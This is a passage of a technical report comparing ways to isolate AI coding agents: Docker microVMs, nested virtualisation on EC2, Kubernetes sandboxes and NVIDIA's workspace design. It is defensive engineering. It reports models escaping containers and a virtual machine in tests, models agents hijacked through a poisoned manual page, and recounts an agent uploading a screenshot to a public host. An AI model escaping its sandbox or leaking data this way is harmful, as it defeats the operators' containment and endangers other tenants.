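### Memory, start-up and set-up

NVIDIA considers the overhead of virtualisation modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. This is probably true of speed, but each Docker sandbox also needs memory and disk space for its own kernel and Docker Engine. Docker's *Architecture* acknowledges the higher resource use and explains that sandboxes do not share images, so three agents that use the same database image keep three copies of it. To give some idea of the scale, an update in August reduced the disk space that Claude sandboxes use by about 3.9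 GB.

Most modern laptops should have enough memory to run one agent at a time in its own microVM. They may not have enough for five microVMs, but five agents working on the same project with the same credentials form one trust group and could share one. Separate microVMs are a better use of memory when they keep different employers' code apart.

Docker says its sandboxes start fast but gives no figure, and one of its articles warns readers not to assume that Firecracker's 125 milliseconds applies. Start-up time matters less because a sandbox keeps its packages and images when stopped, and the user can resume it later. However, secrets and malicious code can also build up in a sandbox that is kept, so NVIDIA recommends destroying and rebuilding the environment on a schedule, such as weekly.

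Rebuilding means repeating the set-up work that the survey's respondents disliked. Docker Sandboxes adds to that work because it leaves most of the user's personal agent settings on the host. An experimental feature from August should help by letting a project describe its whole sandbox in one file, including the agent, environment variables and network ports, so that a single command can recreate it. The file can also contain commands that run on the host. Docker shows these to the user for approval, but a user in a hurry may approve them without reading them.

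These products do not work on some machines or for some projects. Docker says that a developer's machine that is itself a virtual machine must support nested virtualisation. An agent in a Linux guest also cannot test native Mac applications, so a developer of Mac software has to use operating-system restrictions such as Seatbelt, or a spare Mac. With Seatbelt, the agent shares the laptop's kernel, so most of the protection has to come from NVIDIA's three mandatory controls and from installing updates promptly.

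## Amazon EC2 and the limits of running one virtual machine inside another

A company that runs agents on servers usually rents the servers from a cloud provider, and a rented server is usually a virtual machine already. Amazon, which rents out servers through its EC2 service, calls each one an instance. To give every agent its own microVM, as Docker Sandboxes does on a laptop, the company has to run the microVMs inside the instance.

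KVM and similar hypervisors depend on virtualisation features in the processor, which Intel calls VT-x and AMD calls AMD-V. The provider's hypervisor uses them to run the instance and controls which processor features the instance can use. If it hides the virtualisation features, KVM cannot start inside the instance, and neither can Firecracker, which needs KVM. Software can emulate a processor without them, but too slowly for an agent that compiles code and runs tests all day.

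A provider has good reason to hide the processor's virtualization features from its customers' virtual machines. Current processors do not support nesting directly (Ishii, Fukai and Shinagawa, 2025, *NecoFuzz*), so the provider's hypervisor has to reproduce these features in software for each customer who wants them. This is slower and adds complicated code to the layer that keeps customers apart.

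### One disk read through three levels

Nested virtualization has three levels. The provider's hypervisor runs on the physical processor (L0), the customer's hypervisor runs in the rented instance (L1), and the agent runs in a virtual machine inside that instance (L2).

Suppose the coding agent's test program opens a file that its guest kernel does not have in memory. In an ordinary virtual machine, the processor suspends the guest, the virtual machine monitor fetches the data, and the guest resumes. With nesting, the same request takes a longer route:

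1. The inner guest's kernel sends a request to its simulated disk. The processor suspends the inner guest and transfers control to the provider's hypervisor, the only one that runs directly on the hardware.
2. The provider's hypervisor works out that the customer's hypervisor should deal with the request. It copies the details to where the customer's hypervisor expects them and resumes the instance, as if the processor had delivered the request there directly.
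3. The customer's hypervisor passes the request to its virtual machine monitor, which reads the data from a file on the instance's disk. That disk is normally virtual too, so the read may need more work from the provider.
4. The customer's hypervisor executes the instruction that restarts the inner guest. Only the provider's hypervisor can really do this, so the processor suspends the instance, and the provider's hypervisor checks the request and restarts the inner guest.

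The processor has now switched to the provider's hypervisor at least twice instead of once. *Out of Hypervisor (OoH)* (2022) also reports at least twice as many switches and attributes most of the slowdown to them.

Much of the difficulty is in the second and fourth steps. An Intel processor keeps the state of each virtual machine in a control structure with more than 150 fields, many of which restrict the values of others. The customer's hypervisor fills in one of these structures for the inner guest. The provider's hypervisor translates it into a second structure, which is the one the processor uses, and keeps the two consistent. It also has to repeat the processor's checks and make sure the customer has not given the inner guest access to the provider's memory. A mistake could let a customer take over the physical server and reach other customers' instances.

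Ishii and colleagues report that KVM's main files for running one virtual machine inside another contain 1,681 lines of measurable code for Intel processors and 387 for AMD. Further supporting code is mixed in with the rest of KVM. This code is tiny compared with the whole Linux kernel, but it is unusually hard to get right. The researchers' automated tests of KVM, Xen and VirtualBox found six previously unknown vulnerabilities. The developers confirmed all six and fixed four.

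The tests did not include Amazon's Nitro hypervisor or Google's hardened version of KVM, so the result doesn't give a rate of flaws for either company's cloud.

### How much speed nesting costs

Google Cloud's documentation warns that programs limited by the processor may run at least 10% slower in a nested virtual machine, and that programs limited by input and output may slow down more. This difference is expected, because most of a calculation runs directly on the processor, whereas disk and network requests repeatedly force the guest to hand over control.

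In one set of measurements in *Operating the Cloud from Inside Out* (2013), a web application's response time was 17% longer in an ordinary virtual machine than on the host, and another 30% longer in a nested one. In two other sets, the increase from an ordinary virtual machine to a nested one was 32% and 41%. Processors have improved a good deal since 2013, so these figures are probably too high for current hardware.

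A coding agent does both kinds of work. Nesting should slow the compiling of the web application only a little, but it will slow package installation and the database more. The agent also spends much of its time waiting for the language model, and nesting does not lengthen that wait, so the slowdown is tolerable for most coding work. It compares well with gVisor's on tasks that constantly open and close files, though gVisor is likely to be faster for pure computation.

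### What Amazon allows

Until February 2026, anyone who wanted to run microVMs on EC2 had to rent a bare-metal instance, a whole physical server without Amazon's hypervisor on it. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* mentions that many developers rented Mac computers from Amazon because these were the smallest and cheapest bare-metal options. Google and Microsoft had allowed nested virtual machines for years.

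Amazon gave the change so little publicity that some customers missed it. It added nested virtualisation to EC2's programming interface on 12 February without a blog post or press release, according to *AWS Finally Launches Nested Virtualisation on EC2*. *Revisiting Google Cloud Performance for KVM-based CI* (2026), a software tester's comparison of cloud providers published the next day, still reported that EC2 did not support nesting and that bare metal was too expensive and inflexible.

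Amazon first offered nested virtualization on three instance families and has since extended it to 18. AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* lists them.

| Purpose | Instance families that allow nesting |
|---|---|
| General | M7i, M7i-flex, M8i, M8id, M8i-flex |
| Heavy computation | C7i, C7i-flex, C8i, C8id, C8i-flex |
| Large memory | R7i, R7iz, R8i, R8id, R8i-flex, X8i |
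| Fast local storage | I7i, I7ie |

All 18 use Intel processors rather than AMD or Amazon's own Graviton, and none has a graphics processor. The customer's hypervisor must be KVM or Microsoft's Hyper-V. Nesting costs nothing extra, but customers have to turn it on, and they must stop an existing instance before doing so.

Turning on nested virtualization has side effects on Windows. Amazon disables Virtual Secure Mode, which Windows needs for Credential Guard. Credential Guard protects login secrets even if the Windows kernel is compromised. The instance also cannot hibernate, and Windows instances with more than 192 processors cannot use nesting. Losing Credential Guard makes a server's own passwords easier to steal, so anyone who adds nesting to an existing Windows server to isolate an agent should check what else is on that server.

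Amazon is responsible for the physical infrastructure and the isolation between instances, while the customer is responsible for everything inside an instance, including the hypervisor, the inner guests and their data. The customer therefore has to install fixes for KVM and Firecracker, and deal with the consequences if an agent breaks out of its microVM into the instance. The measurement study found that even companies that sell sandboxes can fall weeks or months behind with such fixes. A small team that builds its own nested system may well fall further behind.

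### Ways to avoid nesting

The simplest alternative is to rent a separate instance for each agent, or for each trust group. Amazon's hypervisor is then the security boundary, and Amazon has to maintain it. Agents in one trust group can share an instance and run in ordinary containers.

This arrangement also protects better against leaks through shared parts of a processor. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that Amazon designs EC2 so that customers' instances never share a processor's smallest, fastest caches or run threads on the same core. Amazon doesn't guarantee this for microVMs inside one instance, because it treats them all as one customer's responsibility.

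This approach also works on processors that do not allow nesting, such as Amazon's newest Graviton. Instances with that processor have an isolation layer that Amazon has formally verified, meaning it has proved mathematically that the layer behaves as specified. Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances* reports that Amazon calls this a first for a cloud hypervisor. Customers who need nesting have to use Intel instances, which do not have the verified layer.

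The drawbacks are mostly practical. An instance takes much longer to start than a microVM, and each has its own operating system to keep up to date. Automation can handle much of this. CIAB, a small open-source project, creates an instance with its own temporary login key for each agent sandbox and deletes the instance when the sandbox is deleted, according to CIAB's *AWS EC2*. The operator must still limit what each instance can do elsewhere in the company's Amazon account.

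A physical server lets the customer run microVMs directly on the hardware, without the slowdown from nesting. AWS recommends that customers consider one if their work is sensitive to delays. But the customer then relies on its own hypervisor to separate all the agents, and there is no Amazon hypervisor underneath to limit an escape to part of the machine.

gVisor needs no nesting, so it runs on any of these instances, and it suits agents that seldom install packages. PVM, a variant of KVM that does without the processor's virtualisation features, offers a less established route. Wang (2026), in *A Sandbox Service Built on Kata and PVM*, describes a demonstration of agent sandboxes that used it on Amazon's Kubernetes service.

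Since introducing nesting, Amazon has given customers two more ways around the problem. One is Lambda MicroVMs, launched in June 2026, which gives each user session or agent a Firecracker microVM that Amazon runs and maintains. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026) gives the limits as 16 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and eight hours, on Arm processors only. Eight hours is enough for a bug fix but not for an assistant that keeps its working state for weeks. If a team's web application has to run on Intel servers, an agent on Arm would be testing a different build.

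Nitro Sandboxes, from November, is the more important change. A customer rents an instance and divides some of its processors and memory among sandboxes, each a microVM. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* that the sandboxes run beside the instance, not inside it. Amazon's hypervisor therefore controls them directly, and a disk request does not have to pass through a second hypervisor. Amazon says they run at close to full speed, and it charges only for the instance. In a stricter mode, they also protect an agent's data from the instance's administrator.

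Vaughan-Nichols argues that customers can trust the new feature because Nitro has been in use since 2017. Nitro's age is a good sign, but the software that creates the sandboxes and connects them to disks and networks is new, and Claude Cowork and Docker Sandboxes had most of their flaws in new connecting software. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists three further limits: a customer can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, a sandbox cannot use a graphics processor directly, and sandboxes get only half the compute on instances whose processor cores each run two threads.

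### The cost of twenty agents

Suppose a company runs 20 coding agents, four for each of five customers who do not trust one another. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- Each agent needs two virtual processors (vCPUs) and 8 GB of memory, and all 20 may be busy at once.
- The agents run for eight hours on 22 days a month, and the company pays for no other time.
- An instance costs $0.05 an hour for each vCPU, including 4 GB of memory. This is a round figure chosen for the arithmetic and not a quotation from Amazon, whose prices vary with the region, processor and contract.
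- An instance that hosts sandboxes needs two more vCPUs for its own software. The next available size above 40 vCPUs has 48, and the one after that that fits has 96.
- Nested agents lose 10% of their speed, the low end of Google's estimate, and the company rents enough extra capacity to make up for it.
- The physical server has 96 vCPUs, and the company has to rent all of it at the same rate.
- Storage, network traffic and staff time are left out.

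| Arrangement | vCPUs rented | Cost per hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance per agent | 40 | $2.00 | $352 |
| One instance per customer, agents in containers | 40 | $2.00 | $352 |
| One instance, nested microVMs | 48 | $2.40 | $422 |
| One instance, gVisor | 48 | $2.40 | $422 |
| Nitro Sandboxes, one thread per core | 48 | $2.40 | $422 |
| Nitro Sandboxes, two threads per core | 96 | $4.80 | $845 |
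| Physical server, microVMs | 96 | $4.80 | $845 |

Separate instances are the cheapest option in this example and also give the strongest separation between agents. They are cheapest because the example prices instances in proportion to their size, so 20 small instances cost the same as one large instance with equal capacity, but some of the large one's capacity goes to overhead. A different price per vCPU would scale every row equally without changing their order.

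Nesting can save money when agents are often idle, because they can then share processors. If each of the 20 agents uses its processors only a quarter of the time and needs only 4 GB of memory, together they need about 10 vCPUs on average, but their microVMs still need 80 GB, plus some for the instance itself. An instance with 32 vCPUs and 128 GB would be enough, at $1.60 an hour or $282 a month. That is $70 a month less than separate instances, though the saving would be smaller if the separate instances had less memory. Memory sets the limit here because idle microVMs still occupy most of the memory assigned to them.

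The physical server is expensive only because more than half of it is empty. With two vCPUs set aside for its own software, it has room for 47 agents of the original size. When it is full, each agent costs about 10 cents an hour, the same as on a separate instance. A company could reasonably choose physical servers if it has several hundred agents, or if it starts thousands of sandboxes a day for a few seconds each and would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for instances to start.

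For 20 agents that work through the day, one EC2 instance per customer is probably the best choice if each customer's agents form a trust group. If they don't, one instance per agent is better. The company would need a reason other than price to nest virtual machines, such as tasks that need a clean environment every few minutes.

### Other clouds, Macs and graphics processors

Google's restrictions resemble Amazon's. According to its documentation, Google allows only KVM as the customer's hypervisor and excludes Arm processors, its low-cost E2 machines and all AMD machines except the N4D family. In February 2026, *Revisiting Google Cloud Performance for KVM-based CI* reported that Google's more convenient container services did not let containers use KVM, so customers had to manage the outer virtual machine themselves. Google has since added nested microVMs to its Kubernetes service, as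 Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* describes.

Microsoft Azure has allowed nested virtual machines since at least 2018. In 2022, *Out of Hypervisor (OoH)* cited Microsoft's advice to use them for testing, development and demonstrations, which did not extend to services with paying customers. Microsoft now offers a ready-made option on its Kubernetes service that gives each workload its own virtual machine.

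On Macs with Apple processors, nesting requires an M3 or later and macOS 15 or later. A developer with an older Mac can still run Docker Sandboxes directly on macOS, but not inside a Linux virtual machine on that Mac.

Agents that need a graphics processor, for example to train a small model, have fewer choices on Amazon. None of the instance families that allow nesting includes one, and Nitro Sandboxes cannot pass one through to a sandbox. The simplest solution is to rent a whole instance with a graphics processor for that agent or its trust group. These instances are expensive, so operators will be tempted to run several customers' agents in ordinary containers on one instance, where they would all share a kernel.

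### Agents that need to start virtual machines

Some agents need virtualisation features themselves. An agent that works on a phone application may have to test it in an Android emulator, and one that maintains a sandbox product has to run that product. In these cases the operator has to expose those features to the agent's guest, as arrakis does by default.

Letting the agent's guest use the virtualization features is more dangerous than ordinary nesting, where only the customer's hypervisor can use them. Code in the guest can then send its own requests to the complicated software that reproduces the features, including requests that no normal hypervisor would make. Ishii and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who controls everything inside a virtual machine with nesting enabled.

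Firecracker avoids the problem by hiding the features from its guests. iximiuz Labs, which rents out practice machines for programmers, uses Firecracker by default for this reason and offers Cloud Hypervisor to people who need nesting. Its *Running VMs Inside Playground VMs (Nested Virtualization)* describes the drawback of nesting as a slightly larger attack surface. "Slightly" is fair by lines of code, but may be too mild given the six vulnerabilities and how few people had tested this code before.

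Where the agent runs determines who bears the extra risk. If the operator exposes the features to one agent on a physical server, a flaw in the server's KVM could give that agent control of every other agent there. If the operator rents a separate instance for that agent and turns on nesting, the exposed code is in Amazon's hypervisor, which Amazon must maintain and already has to protect against hostile customers. Renting a separate instance is clearly better for the few agents that need nesting.

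For all the others, the operator should keep the features hidden, even if the agents run in microVMs nested inside an instance. The provider's hypervisor still has to process every suspension of the inner guests, so hiding the features does not put the added code entirely out of an attacker's reach. But a hijacked agent would have to break out of its microVM and take over the instance's kernel before it could use the virtualisation instructions freely against Amazon's hypervisor.

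## Kubernetes and NVIDIA's workspace design: isolating each agent or each node

A company that runs agents for many users usually relies on Kubernetes, which places containers in pods on a cluster's nodes and restarts any that crash. A pod is one or more containers that run together and share a network address. The company can isolate each agent's pod from the node's kernel, or it can let the pods share that kernel and reserve each node for one trust group.

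### Pods, nodes and the shared kernel

A cluster has a control plane, which decides what runs where, and worker nodes, which run the pods. Every instruction goes through the control plane's API server. Each node runs a program called the kubelet, which fetches the list of pods assigned to its node, starts them and reports on their condition. To do this, the kubelet needs credentials for the API server.

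Unless the operator adds rules, Kubernetes places a pod on any node with enough free processor time and memory, regardless of who owns the pod. Agents belonging to several customers can therefore end up on one node, where ordinary containers all share the same kernel. An article published by the CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, calls this kernel a single point of failure. Kubernetes routinely recovers from losing a pod or a node, but a kernel exploit can compromise the node's containers and blind its monitoring software. The article's author works for Edera, a company that sells isolation software, but the description of the problem is accurate.

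### The risk from neighbours

Edera's founder, Alex Zenla, says in LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* that every co-tenant on a shared kernel becomes another attacker. A simple calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose 20 agents run in ordinary containers on one node. Each has a 1% chance of turning hostile in a given month, and a hostile agent manages to escape half the time. The chance that any one agent breaks out is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. A given agent has 19 neighbours and is safe only if none of them breaks out, so the chance that a neighbour harms it is:

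1 − (1 − 0.005)^19 ≈ 0.09

That is about 9% a month, or about 68% over a year if the months are independent. These inputs are assumptions, and a one-half chance of escape is too high for a well-configured container facing an ordinary attacker. It is more plausible for a capable model, since LinuxInsider reports that two leading models from 2025 escaped about half the time in controlled tests, though some of those tests used badly configured containers.

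The table shows how the monthly risk to one agent changes with the number of agents on the node and the strength of the boundary.

| Agents on the node | Escape succeeds half the time | Escape succeeds 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 9.1% | 0.19% |
| 50 | 21.8% | 0.49% |

The formula assumes that the agents turn hostile independently of each other, which fails if they all read the same malicious text, such as a poisoned page in a popular software manual. In the extreme case, the page has a 1% chance each month of hijacking every agent and otherwise hijacks none. The risk to a given agent from its neighbours then falls to about 1%, because no agent is hijacked in 99% of months. But the risk of losing the whole cluster rises. In a cluster of 50 such nodes with independent agents, about five nodes are compromised in a typical month, and the chance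 of losing all 50 at once is negligible. If the shared page succeeds, all 1,000 agents turn hostile in the same month. A stronger kernel boundary stops them from attacking each other but doesn't stop the page from hijacking each one directly. An attacker would also put more effort into a page that a thousand agents read, so 1% may be too low.

The 9% monthly risk also matters little if the 20 agents work for one team, on the same source code and with the same keys, because an agent that breaks out gains almost nothing it didn't have before. It is intolerable if they work for 20 competing companies. An operator can therefore make escapes rarer or group only agents that already share the same data and credentials.

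### Agent Sandbox and the runtime setting

Kubernetes was designed mainly for services that run as many identical copies. An agent usually runs as a single copy, keeps its own files and sits idle for hours between bursts of work. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced Agent Sandbox, an official Kubernetes subproject for such workloads. It adds a Sandbox object, a single pod with a stable network name and optional storage that survives restarts. Operators can pause a Sandbox, resume it or schedule its deletion. According to the Kubernetes project's introduction, they previously had to approximate this by combining three other objects for every agent.

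Despite its name, a Sandbox does not by itself isolate an agent from the node's kernel. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes the project as an orchestrator that leaves isolation to a runtime such as gVisor or Kata Containers. Red Hat (2026) also says a Sandbox does not require Kata or any other particular runtime. The project's shortest example doesn't name a runtime, so an operator who copies it onto a typical cluster gets an ordinary container.

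A field called runtimeClassName makes the difference. To isolate the coding agent, an operator would take these steps:

1. Install gVisor or Kata on the nodes and register it with the cluster under a name.
2. Put that name in the runtimeClassName field of the agent's pod. The project's examples use "gvisor" and "kata-qemu".
3. Create the Sandbox. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a node, and the node's container software looks up the name to find out how to start it.

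The node then starts one gVisor Sentry or one Kata virtual machine for the whole pod. The pod's containers all share that Sentry or guest kernel, so a pod should never hold agents from different trust groups.

Kubernetes' *gVisor Isolation* recommends gVisor where hardware virtualisation is unavailable, since Kata needs nested virtualisation if the node is a virtual machine. Kubernetes' *Kata Containers Isolation* calls Kata the strongest boundary and recommends it for multi-tenant clusters and highly untrusted code. That ranking is too simple, because gVisor exposed fewer risky kernel features than any of the microVM products in the measurement study. The "kata-qemu" setting also selects QEMU, the monitor involved when GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. Operators who choose Kata for security should consider using it with Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor instead.

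Kata has substantial production use. OpenInfra Foundation's *Kata Containers 4.0 Cements the Project's Role as the Open Source Standard* (2026) quotes an engineer at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, who says that Kata is now the secure sandbox for its AI agents. Ant first used Kata for batch jobs and later for its core online services. This is good evidence that Kata works at scale, though it doesn't show how well Kata resists attack. Version 4.0, released in July, made a new Rust runtime the default, so much of Kata's production use has been with older code.

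### Speed, density and compatibility

Starting a pod takes about a second, a noticeable delay when a user messages an idle agent. Agent Sandbox can keep a "warm pool" of pods already running and assign one when an agent needs it. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, report that Google's Kubernetes service can assign 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. Start-up time is therefore a weak reason to prefer ordinary containers, although the waiting pods cost money.

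Google introduced a companion project, Agent Substrate, for operators with tens of millions of mostly idle agents. It moves agents on and off running machines. InfoQ's *Google Donates Agent Substrate and gVisor to the CNCF* (2026) reports that both projects are moving to the CNCF's vendor-neutral governance. Packing agents this densely saves the most money when different customers' agents can share machines, and that sharing makes a boundary around each agent essential.

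gVisor now runs more of the software that agents need than its reputation suggests. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, put three different agents, including OpenClaw, in separate gVisor sandboxes on one rented virtual machine. The agents' web browsers, chat server and language models also ran in gVisor, and one agent had its own Docker engine inside another gVisor sandbox. Perot and Chen admit that nobody needs this particular arrangement, and Docker required some looser settings. But the demonstration shows that one machine can hold several isolated agents without nested virtualisation, even if one of them has to start containers.

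### Making the setting compulsory

A single missing line can leave an agent on the node's kernel, so operators shouldn't rely on everyone remembering it. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* provides rules that the API server applies before accepting a Sandbox. They reject any Sandbox that does not use gVisor, runs in privileged mode, mounts the node's folders or lacks CPU and memory limits. The rules apply to every container in the pod, including those that run only during start-up, so nobody can hide a privileged container beside a well-configured agent.

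An operator who prefers Kata has to edit this policy, because it accepts only gVisor and some of its rules are specific to Google's service. The policy also covers only Sandbox objects, so if users can create ordinary pods, those need a similar rule. Admission rules are very good at preventing mistakes, but they don't replace the security boundary, and they can't restrain an attacker who already controls a node. The Kubernetes documentation warns that certain pods defined directly on a node will run there even if they fail the API server's checks.

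### Reserving a node for one trust group

The simpler approach is to run ordinary containers and keep other groups off the node. The operator marks the node with a taint, which repels any pod that lacks a matching toleration. The group's pods get that toleration and a node selector that keeps them from running elsewhere. If customers write their own pod descriptions, the cluster must add these settings automatically and reject any others, or a customer could request a place on another customer's node.

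Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* says that giving each customer separate nodes causes fewer compatibility and speed problems than sandboxing and makes it easier to charge each customer for what they use. The coding agent can install packages at full speed, and the operator needs no special runtime. The drawback is wasted capacity, because a customer with one small agent still needs a whole node, although that node can be a small virtual machine.

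If a node is reserved for one trust group, an agent that escapes from its container can reach the other containers on the node and the node's attached storage, all of which belong to the agent's own group. The same guidance describes the risk of exposing information as only "slightly lower" with reserved nodes, because each node is still part of a larger cluster and the loss may spread beyond the group.

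### How a shared control plane can undo the separation

The node's kubelet holds credentials for the API server that all the groups share. Other pods on the node, such as those that manage the network, may hold credentials too. An attacker who takes over the node can use these credentials to try to reach the rest of the cluster. Unit 42, a security research group, found that credentials on one customer's dedicated node in a commercial service were enough to list about 100 customer pods and 120 nodes across the cluster.

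The type of boundary therefore also affects whether an escaped agent can reach the kubelet's credentials. An agent that escapes from an ordinary container on a reserved node reaches the machine that holds them. If the container is inside a Kata virtual machine, the agent is still in a guest with no kubelet and must also escape the virtual machine to reach the node. Reserving a node and renting a separate EC2 instance provide similar kernel isolation, but an instance outside any cluster has no kubelet credentials to steal.

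Access rules in the control plane are just as important. If customers never use the Kubernetes API, the operator can be the only one with access to it. If several teams in a company deploy their own agents, each team needs permissions restricted to its own Kubernetes namespace (a named section of the cluster, unrelated to Linux namespaces). A team that can edit another team's settings can turn off that team's other protections.

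Operators who need more separation can give each group a virtual control plane, with its own API server and database. This limits the damage from a mistaken setting, but the groups' pods may still share nodes, and therefore a kernel. A separate cluster for each group removes both problems. It costs more to run, although a cloud provider's managed service takes over some of the work. A separate cluster is probably worth the money for customers who may be hostile and need their own access to the API.

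### Other things the groups must not share

A hijacked agent may be able to reach another group without a kernel exploit. The table lists the main routes and how to close them.

| What to separate | What a hijacked agent could do with it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Service credentials | Send requests to the API server with its pod's permissions | Give agent pods no service-account token |
| Node credentials | Explore the cluster after an escape | Isolate each pod, or use separate clusters |
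| Cloud metadata service | Obtain the node's cloud credentials | Block the service's address for agent pods |
| Storage | Read another group's files or the node's own | Forbid mounts of the node's folders, and never pass on used volumes |
| Network | Contact other groups' pods | Deny all connections by default, then allow the necessary ones |

A service-account token lets software in a pod use the Kubernetes API. Most agents don't need this access, but Kubernetes supplies a token by default. The admission policy for Agent Sandbox requires operators to turn this default off and also blocks a second, manual way of adding a token.

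Cloud providers run a metadata service at a fixed address, where software on a rented machine can look up details about that machine, often including temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account. The admission policy keeps sandboxes off the node's own network connection, and its developers say this effectively blocks the metadata service. On some clouds, however, a pod can also reach the service through its ordinary connection, so the operator should test this from inside a pod and block the address explicitly.

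Persistent volumes, the disks that Kubernetes attaches to pods, belong to the whole cluster, and a volume may outlast the pod that used it. The Kubernetes guidance recommends a separate storage class for each group. If groups share a class, it recommends setting that class to delete volumes after use, so that one group's disk can't pass to another.

By default, every Kubernetes pod can connect to every other pod, and the traffic is unencrypted. Network policies can restrict these connections, but only if the cluster's network plugin supports them. Otherwise, a policy can be created but has no effect, so an operator may wrongly believe that two customers are separate. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* advises operators whose tenants run untrusted code to combine strict network policies with pod sandboxing.

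Outgoing traffic needs the same attention. In Perot and Chen's demonstration, OpenClaw took a screenshot that its web interface could not display, so it uploaded the picture to a temporary image-hosting site and replied with the link. The picture showed a public web page, and no one had attacked the agent. If the screen had shown a confidential document, the upload would have leaked it, and gVisor would not have prevented the leak.

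### NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace

NVIDIA's AI Red Team recommends a separate kernel for agents but does not require one. The *Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design*, from another part of NVIDIA and last updated in June 2026, sets a stricter standard for businesses that give their employees always-on agents. It puts each employee's agent in a virtual machine that the business manages, and the employee's laptop only displays the work.

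NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* calls container isolation insufficient for agents. It argues that an agent's main ability is running arbitrary code, even when the task looks like sorting email, and that an escape from the container could reach other workloads on the same kernel. It therefore requires at least a single-tenant virtual machine, and a dedicated physical host in the strictest cases. Kata's virtual machines also meet the minimum. A language model that only answers requests and runs no code may stay in a container.

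This argument is strong where strangers share a node, but weaker for an ordinary container on a virtual machine reserved for one employee, because no one else's workloads run there. That arrangement could meet NVIDIA's requirement, since the reserved machine is a single-tenant virtual machine. NVIDIA's standard design still has an advantage over a reserved node, because the employee's virtual machine runs on top of a Kubernetes node and does not contain the kubelet.

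NVIDIA's *Red Hat OpenShift Virtualization Reference Implementation* describes how to build the system on Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. Each employee gets a persistent Linux or Windows virtual machine and signs in through a broker that grants short-lived sessions. The network blocks all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations, and a person must approve changes to important company systems. A later phase adds restrictions inside the virtual machine, such as NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox.

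The boundary is around each user, so one employee's email agent and coding agent are in the same trust group unless the second phase separates them. Employees may also share data through network storage, which poses the same danger as Docker's shared store of skills, so shared folders should be read-only where possible.

NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* considers what happens if an attacker becomes administrator inside the virtual machine through a kernel flaw like Copy Fail. The company can still detect unusual traffic from outside, stop the virtual machine, cancel the employee's login and rebuild the system from a clean image, because none of these steps depends on the compromised kernel. As with OpenClaw, someone also has to check any saved files that survive the rebuild.

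NVIDIA's design doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the hypervisor or the control plane, which is left to whoever provides the virtualisation. That is a reasonable limit for a reference design, but this is the failure that would affect the most people, since many employees' virtual machines can share a node. A dedicated physical host avoids that sharing, but the control plane is still a danger if the same cluster manages all the hosts.

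NVIDIA's separate guidance on workload isolation is more cautious about sharing nodes. It describes a node that holds virtual machines from several tenants as inherently less secure than one with a single tenant, and recommends one tenant per node where possible. A company could reasonably let colleagues' virtual machines share a node and apply the stricter advice to outside customers. Graphics processors need extra care in both cases. NVIDIA's *Deployment Tiers* requires operators to wipe graphics memory, caches and local disks before another user gets access to them.

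### The case for ordinary containers

Many agents do not need this much isolation. In Nutanix's *Can Containers Contain AI Agents?* (2026), Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security says that standard containers can suit a trusted workload with narrow credentials and limited outgoing traffic, if a boundary failure would do little harm. Containers start quickly, and staff who already use Kubernetes know how to run them. Cohen also warns that a microVM with production credentials and an open network connection can put more at risk than a carefully restricted container.

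Octopus Deploy's *Sandboxing AI Agents* goes further, arguing that the word "sandbox" means little for an agent that has one specialised job and is shared by many people. Such an agent acts only by calling tools, which are typically web services, so a company can secure them as it usually secures web services. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, accepts that sandboxes benefit the general-purpose assistants that people set up for themselves.

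The disagreement with NVIDIA is mostly about what the agent can run. A support agent, for example, might have three fixed tools that find a ticket, look up an order and draft a reply for a person to send. It has no command line and installs no packages. A virtual machine would not stop a hijacker from misusing those tools. To attack the kernel, the hijacker would first have to find a flaw in the agent's software that let them run code. An ordinary container with Kubernetes' stricter settings is enough for this agent, and the operator's time is better spent deciding which orders it can look up.

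The coding agent is different because it routinely runs strangers' code. Ordinary containers are reasonable for it only on a node reserved for its trust group, and even then the operator has to prevent the node's credentials from giving access to the rest of the cluster. For the company with five customers and four coding agents each, five reserved nodes, one per customer, would be acceptable if the customers are established businesses with contracts and have no access to the API. If anyone with an email address can sign up, each agent should also run in gVisor or Kata, so that a stranger who exploits a kernel flaw doesn't immediately gain control of a machine inside the cluster.

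## The UK AI Security Institute's test environments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new AI models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, sometimes before their public release. It has to choose a security boundary before it knows whether the model could break it, because the purpose of the tests is to find out what the model can do. The boundary therefore has to hold against a more capable model than the evaluators expect.

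The test conditions add to the risk. Developers usually release models with filters that block dangerous requests, and AISI can switch some of these off to measure what a model can do without them. Some tasks require the model to attack a computer. Evaluators also can't easily predict which tools a model will need, so they can't limit it to a few fixed ones, as a company can with a customer support agent.

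### The Inspect toolkit

AISI runs its tests with Inspect, its own open-source evaluation software. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a set of plugins that AISI released in August 2025 to isolate the model under test. AISI had found existing sandboxes too limited. Some, for example, let a model run Python safely but gave it no access to files or the internet. Such limits can make a model look less capable than it is.

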